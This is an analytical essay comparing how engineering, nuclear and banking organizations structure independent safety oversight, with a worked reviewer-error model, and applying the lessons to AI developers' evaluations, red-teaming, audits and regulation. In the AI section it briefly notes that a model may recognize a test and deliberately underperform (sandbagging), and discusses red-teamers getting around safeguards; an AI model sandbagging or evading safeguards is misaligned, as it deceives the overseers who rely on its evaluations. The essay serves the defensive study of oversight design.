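In every case, the organization being checked or its parent pays the safety staff. The cases differ in how far the staff are from the person who controls both their careers and the delivery date. In the Nimrod team, that person was their own leader. At Naval Reactors it is the director, so a shipyard manager has no say over a field representative's promotion. Too many levels of management can also be a problem, because each manager may soften a warning. SpaceNews reported Bowman saying that his program was probably among the flattest organizations,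 which left few people between an objection and the director.

The accidents also differ in whether anyone recognized the danger beforehand. At Texas City and Boeing, insiders noticed the problems and raised them, but could not get anyone to act. A separate reporting line might have helped, provided it led to someone with money or authority. On the Nimrod, nobody noticed that the entry for the hot-air duct was wrong, so a separate line would only have sent the same mistaken report to someone else.

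Several cases count against a simple preference for separating safety from delivery. Naval Reactors puts both under one director and has the best record in the table. QinetiQ was outside the Nimrod team, and the quality assurance auditors at Davis-Besse were outside the engineering department, yet both approved bad work. NASA's head of safety reported to the top of the agency and still left the question of photographing Columbia to the shuttle's managers. Separation seems to do much more to protect people who already have an objection than to help them find one.

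People also had formal authority to stop work more often than they used it. In its initial briefings, NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board found that the agency did not work that way. Boeing's representatives could have withheld approval of MCAS but had little reason to, since the design met the rules as Boeing read them and their colleagues had dismissed the concern.

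Some organizations require managers to respond to an objection, which makes them rely less on individual courage. At Naval Reactors, the laboratory has to explain in writing why it rejected a dissent. A British nuclear operator has to tell its regulator why it rejected its committee's advice, and a British military duty holder can record an objection that a senior officer must personally overrule. These rules are probably easier to copy than Naval Reactors' steady funding or its long-serving engineers.

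Independent oversight of this quality is expensive. In 2003 Naval Reactors had about five times as many people in its field offices as the FAA later had overseeing Boeing. If an organization spends little on independent oversight, its overseers will see only a small sample of the work. Embedding safety staff in delivery teams costs less to set up, but it leaves fewer people comparing reports across projects.

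### Reviews in series and in parallel

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) offers a simple model for weighing some of these trade-offs. It builds on the political scientist Martin Landau's argument that overlapping offices can make government more reliable, much as a second engine does for an aircraft. The paper extends that argument to two kinds of error, approving something unsafe and blocking something safe, and applies it to NASA. An extra reviewer makes one error rarer and the other more common. Which error becomes rarer depends on how the reviews are connected.

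In a series arrangement, every reviewer must approve before work goes ahead. A hazard gets through only if all of them miss it, but any one of them can hold up safe work by mistake. In a parallel arrangement, one approval is enough, so safe work is rarely held up, but a hazard gets through if even one reviewer misses it.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described the same trade-off in companies in the 1980s. They called the series arrangement a hierarchy and the parallel one a polyarchy, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains. The paper also describes later work showing that organizations that require everyone's approval rarely act on new options. This drawback is easy to overlook because no one investigates an improvement that a review board turned down.

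Which error matters more depends on the work. In a later book, *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies*, Heimann compared NASA with the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), looking at how the FDA handled new AIDS treatments. Delaying a shuttle launch by a month mostly costs money, but delaying a useful AIDS drug by a year can lead to deaths, so the case for adding another mandatory reviewer is weaker at the FDA.

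An organization can also have a parallel arrangement without intending to. If a manager who is refused can ask someone else, one approval is enough, regardless of the official procedures. Something like this happened when a second shift at Alaska Airlines remeasured the worn jackscrew.

### A worked example

Suppose a delivery team misses 10 percent of the serious hazards in its own work. The company can add one reviewer, who must approve the work before it goes ahead.

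One candidate is an outsider who doesn't know the design well. The team misses 10 percent of serious hazards and he misses 40 percent of those, so 4 percent of all serious hazards get through.

The other candidate is an insider who knows the design much better but learned it from the team. She shares half of the team's misses, perhaps because she accepts the same assumption about how fast pressure can rise. That lets through 5 percent of all hazards. Of the other 5 percent that the team misses, she overlooks only one in ten, which adds 0.5 percent. The total of 5.5 percent is higher than with the outsider, even though she is far better at spotting hazards outside the team's blind spots.

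The result depends on *s*, the fraction of the team's misses that she shares. She misses *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) of them altogether, which equals the outsider's 0.4 when *s* = 1/3. She is therefore the better choice if she shares less than a third of the team's misses. If the outsider were so badly informed that he missed 70 percent, that threshold would rise to two-thirds.

The company could also use both. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5 percent of safe work, and their mistakes are unrelated, then 90.25 percent of safe work (0.95 × 0.95) passes both reviews and 9.75 percent is blocked.

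| Review after the team's own checks | Serious hazards that get through | Safe work wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider only | 4% | 5% |
| Insider only | 5.5% | 5% |
| Both must approve | 2.2% | 9.75% |
| Either can approve | 7.3% | 0.25% |

The value of the second reviewer depends on how common serious hazards are. If 100 of 10,000 changes to a plant contain a serious hazard, adding the insider to the outsider stops about two more of these hazards and wrongly holds up about 470 more safe changes. Those delays are justified if each hazard could destroy a reactor, but not for most software updates. People who face that many needless delays will start looking for ways around the review.

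The example assumes that a reviewer's objection always stops the work. If the outsider can only advise and managers accept half of his objections, 7 percent of hazards get through, which makes him less useful than an insider whose objections always lead to a fix. To match her, he would need managers to accept three out of four of his objections. Airline safety managers and EDF's inspectors work under this kind of limit, so their influence over managers matters about as much as their skill at finding hazards.

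### When the checkers depend on each other

Adding a reviewer can also change how the first team behaves. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, examines proposals made after the September 11 attacks to post more guards at US nuclear plants. Extra guards could cause a failure, for instance if one helped attackers. Guards might also become less careful because they relied on one another, or those running the plant might take more risks because they felt better protected.

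In the worked example, the outsider's review becomes worthless if the team relies on it so heavily that the team's own miss rate rises from 10 to 25 percent, because the outsider misses 40 percent of what the team misses, and 40 percent of 25 percent is 10 percent. An increase that large seems unlikely among competent engineers, but a smaller one would still cancel some of the benefit. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security, replied to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that these arguments show only that a plant must think carefully about the number of guards, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same reply applies to safety reviews, since a company can measure whether its teams' own checks are getting worse.

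Hazards that everybody overlooks are harder to measure because they leave no record until something goes wrong. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculated that a panel of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean they were identical, removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. The judges' random errors still average out, so the panel's verdicts are steadier than one person's but almost as biased. A safety committee staffed by people from the same department could therefore look more reliable than it is. Arbuzov tested only one of the model's 31 applications against measured numbers, so the model is better for comparing designs than for predicting error rates.

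Researchers can study shared mistakes unusually well in AI models because they can give many models the same cases. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that had to approve or reject items such as computer programs and factual claims. Asking the same model repeatedly was almost useless because it usually repeated its mistakes. Using open models from different families worked better, but their errors still had an estimated correlation of about 0.6.

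Shared errors do the most damage when every reviewer has to approve. If five reviewers each wrongly approve a bad proposal a quarter of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will approve it about once in a thousand times. As their errors become more alike, that rate rises toward one in four, the same as with one reviewer.

Li and Hai also found that when reviewers' errors are more alike on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality. The three organizations that worked on the Nimrod safety case all already believed the aircraft was safe, so their agreement should have given little reassurance.

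In the study, about 82 percent of the improvement over simple majority voting came from choosing the number of approvals according to how serious each kind of error is. The rest came from allowing for errors the reviewers shared. The reviewers were AI models working on short test questions, so these proportions may not hold for engineers. Still, the study suggests that a company should probably decide how much delay it will accept to avoid one serious accident before it argues about who sits on the review board.

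### Evidence beyond individual cases

*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes a computer simulation of the independent technical authority that NASA created that year. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had long worked with the agency. The model had nine linked parts, including launch pressure, safety staffing, learning from incidents and the authority itself.

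The team ran the simulation 200 times, varying its assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long period, though its effectiveness declined slowly because years of success made safety look like a solved problem. In the other runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then collapsed. Accidents brought it more resources, but by then it had lost too much credibility to use them well, and its overloaded staff granted many waivers so flights could continue.

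The 75 percent figure from these runs depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it is not the probability that NASA's reform would succeed. NASA also helped pay for the work. The simulation is more useful for showing how a formally independent office could fail. Senior engineers who held the authority's warrants had their own budgets and managers, but they relied on "trusted agents" who also worked on the projects. These agents supplied much of the information the warrant holders used to make decisions, and they faced the schedule pressure that the new structure was supposed to keep out.

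In the model, the number of waivers rose only after risk had begun to climb, so it was a poor early warning. The backlog of incidents under investigation grew sooner. Another promising indicator was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, because employees know which jobs carry prestige. Nobody could check these predictions properly, since NASA soon moved the authority into its centers' engineering departments.

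Banks allow a larger comparison. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected, among other things, whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. According to an earlier version of the paper, they collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies.

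Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was followed by a lower risk of such losses and higher returns on assets. The link with lower risk remained when Ellul and Yerramilli, in the 2010 version of their paper, allowed for size, profitability, the chief executive's incentives and fixed differences between banks.

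This is better evidence than any single accident, because the researchers compared many organizations, including ones that came through the crisis well. But strong risk managers weren't assigned to banks at random. A cautious board may both hire a powerful chief risk officer and avoid bad loans, and statistical controls can remove only part of that problem. The score also combines seniority, pay and committee activity, so we can't tell from it whether independence or status made the difference. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found that those whose boards set explicit limits on risk performed better. Regulators had pushed banks to adopt such practices, and their other demands may explain some of the gain.

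It is uncertain how far the finding extends to engineering. A bank's risk manager can often express the danger as a sum of money and compare it with the profit on a loan, while an engineer who doubts a valve may have only an argument. Failures are also easier to see in a bank, because bad loans appear in its accounts within a few years, whereas a refinery can run for decades with an undersized relief system.

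In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019), David Provan, Andrew Rae and Sidney Dekker distinguished "safety work", such as writing reports and running audits, from the "safety of work", or how safely people do the dangerous job. Much of what the safety professionals did was safety work. Their earlier literature review, *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (2017), found that a safety professional's influence depended on relationships with managers and personal beliefs as well as formal position, and that there was little good evidence about the role.

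Observing people closely can show how an office loses touch with operations, but it doesn't measure accidents. The research does show that a company that moves its safety staff into a separate office and then demands monthly statistics from them may end up with more paperwork and less contact with the plant, a problem that doesn't appear on an organization chart. Staff at RAF Waddington made much the same complaint after the Nimrod reforms.

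### Woods's four requirements

Woods said that a safety office must be independent, involved, informed and informative to avoid this fate. He was answering congressional staff who were reviewing NASA's plans after the Columbia accident and had asked him how to design such an office.

An independent office challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk. People outside the normal chain of command should choose its leaders and hold them accountable. An involved office takes part in everyday decisions, such as whether to grant waivers. To be informed, an office has to find out how people actually do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine. An informative office uses that knowledge to change decisions, for example by showing where limited money would reduce risk most.

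Independence and involvement conflict because a specialist who spends time with a team learns its assumptions along with its work. In the worked example, an outsider who stays away misses more hazards because he knows less. If he joins the team's meetings for a year, he will miss fewer through ignorance but may come to share more of the team's blind spots. He may also have helped make the decisions he is supposed to question.

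Woods warned that giving a safety office a voice at the top of an organization can disconnect it from the work below, which describes NASA's headquarters safety staff in 2003 fairly well.

Britain's nuclear regulator expects companies to separate advisers from challengers. This eases the conflict between the two roles, but a company then has to keep the challengers well enough informed to be useful. Naval Reactors brings senior field staff back to headquarters, which limits their loyalty to the shipyard but does not correct assumptions that the shipyard and headquarters share.

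Woods suggested giving the office its own money to spend on solving problems. NASA did this with its Engineering and Safety Center, which had a budget of $45 million in 2004. According to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004), the center handled 49 requests in its first six months. About a quarter came from NASA itself. Individual engineers, safety specialists and senior managers sent most of the others on their own initiative, and at least two requests were anonymous. People were bringing the center their problems, which is a good sign that it offered more than objections. An official there also said the center could stop a flight, which would be more authority than its advisory role suggests.

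Woods compared safety to a shared fishery, in which each boat gains by taking a little more and the stock eventually collapses. A production manager who uses up a little safety margin each month is in a similar position. The usual remedy is a central authority that orders everyone to take less, but Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, found that such orders often work badly and that several overlapping authorities can do better. On this view, overlap between advisers, a safety office and a regulator is worthwhile, provided they don't all rely on the same data. The analogy is limited, though, because fishermen usually notice when the catch falls, while a thinner safety margin may have no visible effect until an accident.

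### Accidents, hindsight and reforms

The nine arrangements are a poor sample for judging which structure is safest. Most are here because a disaster led someone to investigate, and Naval Reactors is here partly because the Columbia investigators praised it. Ordinary organizations with neither a famous accident nor an admired record are mostly missing. If 80 percent of companies embed their safety staff and the arrangement makes no difference to safety, about 80 percent of accidents will happen at companies with embedded staff. An accident report can't show how many similar companies had the same reporting lines and had no accident.

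Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Before the Columbia accident, foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one in ten of the flights with usable pictures, and each of those shuttles returned safely. An engineer who had asked NASA to ground the fleet after an earlier foam strike would have seemed wrong for years. Investigators can find the email in which someone warned of the accident, but they rarely count the emails warning of accidents that never happened. Without that count, nobody can tell whether managers ignored a reliable warning or one of many false alarms.

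This also affects the model. The worked example treats 10 percent and 40 percent as known, but a company that has never had a serious accident cannot directly measure how often its reviewers miss serious hazards. It can plant faults in a design and see who finds them, or have two reviewers examine the same work separately and compare their lists, but neither method will reveal a hazard that nobody in the company has thought of.

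Reforms are also hard to judge because organizations change so much at once after a disaster. The Ministry of Defence did so after the Nimrod loss, and Boeing's internal changes overlapped with a new law and closer FAA control. An improvement could come from any one of the changes, or from the fright the accident gave everyone. Even without reform, an organization that has had an exceptionally bad year will probably have a better one next.

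Checklists of completed reforms can also mislead. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), seven members of the group that assessed NASA's preparations to resume shuttle flights added their own observations. They warned that judging the recommendations one at a time could leave an impression of accomplishment that did not give the full picture of NASA's effort. An agency can check off appointing a technical authority, funding it and issuing its warrants before anyone has refused a waiver that a program manager badly wanted.

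## Which safety functions at AI developers need independence

Safety staff at an AI developer do about ten jobs, and the same reporting line would not suit all of them. Someone who repairs training data has to work with the people running the training, but someone who judges whether the finished model is safe should not depend on those people for a promotion.

The table gives a placement for each job, labeled "evidence" if several cases from other industries support it and "judgment" if it rests mainly on reasoning. Nobody seems to have compared the results of different arrangements at AI developers, so even the placements labeled "evidence" rely on experience in fields such as nuclear power and aviation.

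| Function | Placement | What matters most | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and data | Embedded | Appraisal | Judgment |
| Safeguard engineering | Embedded, with someone else owning the standards | Stop authority over exceptions | Evidence for separate standards; otherwise judgment |
| Monitoring of models in use | Embedded, with regular reports to someone outside | Stop authority | Evidence |
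| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Hybrid | Reporting line and access | Evidence |
| Red-teaming | Separate, with some outsiders | Access | Mostly judgment |
| Writing the safety case | Embedded | Technical competence | Evidence |
| Challenging the safety case | Separate | Appraisal and promotion | Evidence |
| Decision to train or release | A research or product executive, with agreement from outside that line | Stop authority | Evidence for release; judgment for training |
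| Incident investigation | Separate for serious incidents | Reporting line | Evidence |
| Internal audit | Separate, under the board | Reporting line and budget | Mostly judgment |

### Building and running the safeguards

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The staff who do it need to know the training run in detail and do much of their work before or during it, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for embedding them in delivery teams. Their choices of examples and scoring rules may annoy colleagues who want higher test scores or a shorter run. The main protection these staff need is a performance appraisal that credits safety work. At the Texas City refinery, managers completed fewer process safety actions after BP stopped counting them toward bonuses, though this evidence comes from only one site.

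Safeguard engineers build the filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help. They need to know the product and how people try to get around its limits. A stricter filter blocks more harmless questions, so product managers will often want a looser one. The engineers can stay in the product team if someone outside it decides how many dangerous requests the filter may miss and must approve any exception. SUBSAFE divided the work this way, whereas the space shuttle's program manager could waive requirements over engineers' objections.

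Monitoring staff watch for misuse by customers and misbehavior by the model. They need live records and someone on duty at all hours. Cutting off a customer costs money, and stopping a model that employees are using delays their work. The Toledo fire and OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour delay in September suggest that the person on duty needs the power to order a stop without finding an executive first. Somebody outside the team should still see the full record of alerts and stops, because summaries can leave out serious events, as BP's combined safety reports left out fatal accidents.

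### Measuring the danger

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators need to understand both the model and the weapon, and a bad result can delay a launch. Schuett (2023) noted in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and may play down worrying results without meaning to. Boeing's representatives noticed problems with MCAS early but had no good way to raise them outside the program. Evaluators should therefore work beside the researchers but report to someone who does not run research, much as BP's specialists did after 2010.

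Access matters even more at AI developers than in older industries, because a model may recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several outside groups access to models' written reasoning, where they could look for signs of sandbagging. Even a fully independent evaluator could unknowingly clear a dangerous model if she sees only its answers.

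Red-teamers attack a model to find ways around its safeguards. They need skill at attacking more than knowledge of the design, and their successes embarrass the engineers who built the safeguards. Outsiders help because they are less likely to share the builders' assumptions, although the model of two checkers supports this only with invented numbers. Red-teamers also need freedom to report what they find. OpenAI said it never made payment depend on results, but its contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing, even if they found something alarming in an unreleased model.

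### Making the case and deciding

The training or product team should write the safety case, since it knows the system and will have to fix any gaps. The Nimrod team left most of this work to a contractor and did not read the results carefully.

The challenger should have had no part in the work and should not hope for a job from the people who did it. The Davis-Besse reactor and Nimrod aircraft cases showed that such independence is not enough. A challenger also needs the raw test results, time to read them and a right to a written answer. OpenAI's dissent reports provide the written answer but don't clearly guarantee an independent author.

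An AI model can do damage before its release, so independent challenge has to come before training and internal use as well as before release. Checking a refinery before startup or an airliner before its first flight catches much more of the danger than checking an AI model only before release.

The executive who runs the work should remain answerable for the decision to train or release a model. But someone outside research and product should have to agree, with a board committee settling disputes. NASA's technical authorities and SUBSAFE both limit program managers in this way. The case for requiring this agreement is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because the developer can't switch off downloaded copies as it can a model on its own servers.

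### Investigating and auditing

Incident investigators need computer logs and frank accounts from engineers. They may also have to criticize the head of research or the head of safety, so for serious incidents they should report to the board. The Chemical Safety Board, the Columbia investigators and Haddon-Cave all traced accidents to decisions by senior managers, a conclusion those managers' own staff would have found hard to write down. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, response teams contain an incident and look for its root cause, and the company may hold a later review "if needed". The response teams have to begin the investigation, but they should not make the final judgment about their own managers' role in the incident.

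Internal auditors check whether all the other safety functions work as the company claims. They need to know how to test an organization's controls, and they need to know enough about AI to notice when an explanation makes no sense. Because their findings can embarrass any executive, the board should hire them and approve their budget.

### A worrying test shortly before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in eight working days. The model scores 62 on a test of whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer had decided beforehand that a score of 60 would be a warning.

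In a fully embedded arrangement, the evaluator works for the manager of the launch. Within an hour she finds that the test gave the model a search tool that customers won't have. This is a fair reason to repeat the test, and the launch goes ahead after the new score is 57. But nobody would have looked so hard for a mistake if the first score had been 57. Even if nobody lies, repeating the test after every bad score and stopping at the first good one can clear a dangerous model. If such a model has a one-in-four chance of scoring below 60 each time, up to three repeats will clear it 58 percent of the time (1 − 0.75³).

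A fully separate safety office gets the score of 62 and sends it to the chief executive. The launch team replies that the search tool spoiled the test. The office can't tell whether that is true, and the records it asks for take four days to arrive. If the office can only advise, the chief executive hears two groups of experts disagree and may well keep the launch date. If the office has a veto, it can stop the launch, but it doesn't know the product well enough to say which change to the filters would make the model safe.

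In a hybrid arrangement, the evaluator sits with the launch team and finds the search tool just as quickly, but she reports to a head of evaluations outside research. The head of evaluations, the challenger and the board committee all receive the score the same day. A rule written before the test requires three repeats after any correction, and all three count. The scores are 57, 63 and 61, which average just over 60.

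Nobody can now be sure that the model is below the danger threshold. OpenAI's framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. If this developer does the same, the model needs stronger safeguards before release. The safeguard engineers tighten the filter, red-teamers attack it, and the launch team revises the safety case for the challenger to examine.

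That work is unlikely to fit into eight days. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies covered by the EU's AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A new evaluation on that schedule would delay the release by at least 12 business days. The research executive might propose giving the model to a few vetted customers in the meantime, but someone outside research would have to agree.

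If the model was harmless, the company has lost more than two weeks. The hybrid arrangement could also fail if the test contained the wrong questions or the model deliberately underperformed, because everyone would be relying on the same scores. In that case, a biologist with a different test would help more than another manager with a veto.

### Three lines and the EU code

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, had earlier sorted these functions using the three lines model. Research leads and product managers would own the risks as the first line, risk and legal teams would support and challenge them as the second, and internal audit would check both as the third. Schuett thought developers should generally avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, noting that these teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. That fits the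 case for embedding the people who build safeguards in delivery teams. But lawyers and risk managers can't challenge a biology test by themselves, so the second line needs its own scientists.

Schuett found no high-quality studies showing that the three lines model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit was a little better. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. These perceptions are weak evidence that risk actually fell, especially for dangers that have not yet caused an accident.

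The stronger part of the argument is that part-time directors depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and an internal auditor can tell them how far to trust that estimate. Schuett suggested that auditors sit in on discussions of evaluation results, check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Checking that the framework is followed is important because pausing a model is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to decide their safeguards are adequate.

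*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) compares audits of a model's behavior, which go out of date quickly and can hold up releases, with audits of governance, which cost less and stay useful for longer. The paper puts major releases at roughly one every 110 days, so auditing one model a year would miss about two out of three. Internal auditors should therefore spend most of their time checking whether evaluators and challengers can do their jobs, and leave most model testing to the evaluators.

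The EU code comes closest to turning these ideas into a rule. It names four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to executives who run activities such as research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive who must not also run those activities.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board or a similar body.

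A developer that follows this division, as appropriate to its risks, counts as having defined responsibilities clearly, though it may try to satisfy the code in another way. An executive who runs both research and safety, as Mia Glaese has at OpenAI since July, would not qualify for the monitoring role. OpenAI may have given that role to someone else, but its public framework assigns oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary and names no executive for monitoring.

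The European Commission's code also requires developers to explain to the EU's AI Office how they decided to proceed with a model, including any influence from outside evaluators. This is a weaker version of the British nuclear rule, because it doesn't specifically require developers to report advice they rejected.

### State laws and outside audits

California, New York and Illinois have based their frontier AI laws on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework that covers danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluations and internal governance, but they have a lot of freedom over the governance. New York's original law required developers to designate senior compliance staff. The amended version instead requires them to describe their internal governance, according to Cooley's *New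 York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York will begin enforcing the law in January 2027.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, but can require them to be read on its premises.

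The audit mainly tests whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, so a company with a vague framework may pass easily. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the responsible senior staff enough power. This is more useful because it could expose a head of safety who can't overrule anyone. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the Nimrod team did with QinetiQ. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

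Illinois also requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. The person who files a report gets monthly updates, and directors and officers see reports at least quarterly, except those that accuse them. An embedded evaluator could use this channel to bypass her manager, but a quarterly report would reach the board too late for a launch eight days away.

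Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed going further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computer security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal has four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible.

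The paper also proposes barring companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, requiring cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, and creating a body to audit the auditors. These rules would address gaps in the Illinois law. Some contributors work at organizations that test AI models, so they know the practical problems well but could also gain from more demand for audits.

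### Objections

Few people can judge frontier models. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI had outside reviewers check its methods over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure on their advice and recorded why it had rejected some suggestions. These limits on people and equipment are a good reason to keep the hardest evaluations inside the company and let outsiders check the methods. A large developer could also have staff from one model's team challenge another team's work, much as the two Naval Reactors laboratories reviewed each other's designs.

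An independent safety office could lose access to models and struggle to attract talent. Good researchers want to work on the newest models with plenty of computing power, and they may avoid an office that sees models late. Naval Reactors addressed career concerns by making its field offices a route to the program's top jobs. The EU code calls for evaluation teams to get adequate computing power, staff and engineering help and, where appropriate, the model versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer that won't guarantee these things would do better to keep evaluators inside research with a protected reporting line than to move them into a separate office.

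Many safety methods are also part of how developers build models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer. This makes the model both more useful and safer, so separating the safety work would split one job between two departments. That is a convincing reason to embed alignment training and most safeguard engineering in delivery teams, but it doesn't justify letting the same people judge the result. In submarine construction, the Navy has someone other than the welders check compliance.

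The most serious objection is that outside review could become a formality. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticized plans that would require a company to halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Westover argued that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to let development continue.

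Making a reviewer independent does not give her a reliable way to measure the risk. The Nimrod case supports this concern, since QinetiQ approved a bad safety case in a field with much better-established methods than AI. But internal reviewers would have the same problem and probably more pressure to approve. When a reviewer can't tell whether a model is safe, her review still protects people if the rule is to delay the release. If the release goes ahead unless she can prove danger, her review will do little except make the company look careful.

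Westover also argued that reviews before release come too late, partly because someone could steal a dangerous model or the methods behind it first. This is another reason to put the challenge before training and internal use. Westover would also have governments slow AI development now, whatever individual safety cases conclude. A company's safety staff can't make that decision for the whole industry, however independent they are.
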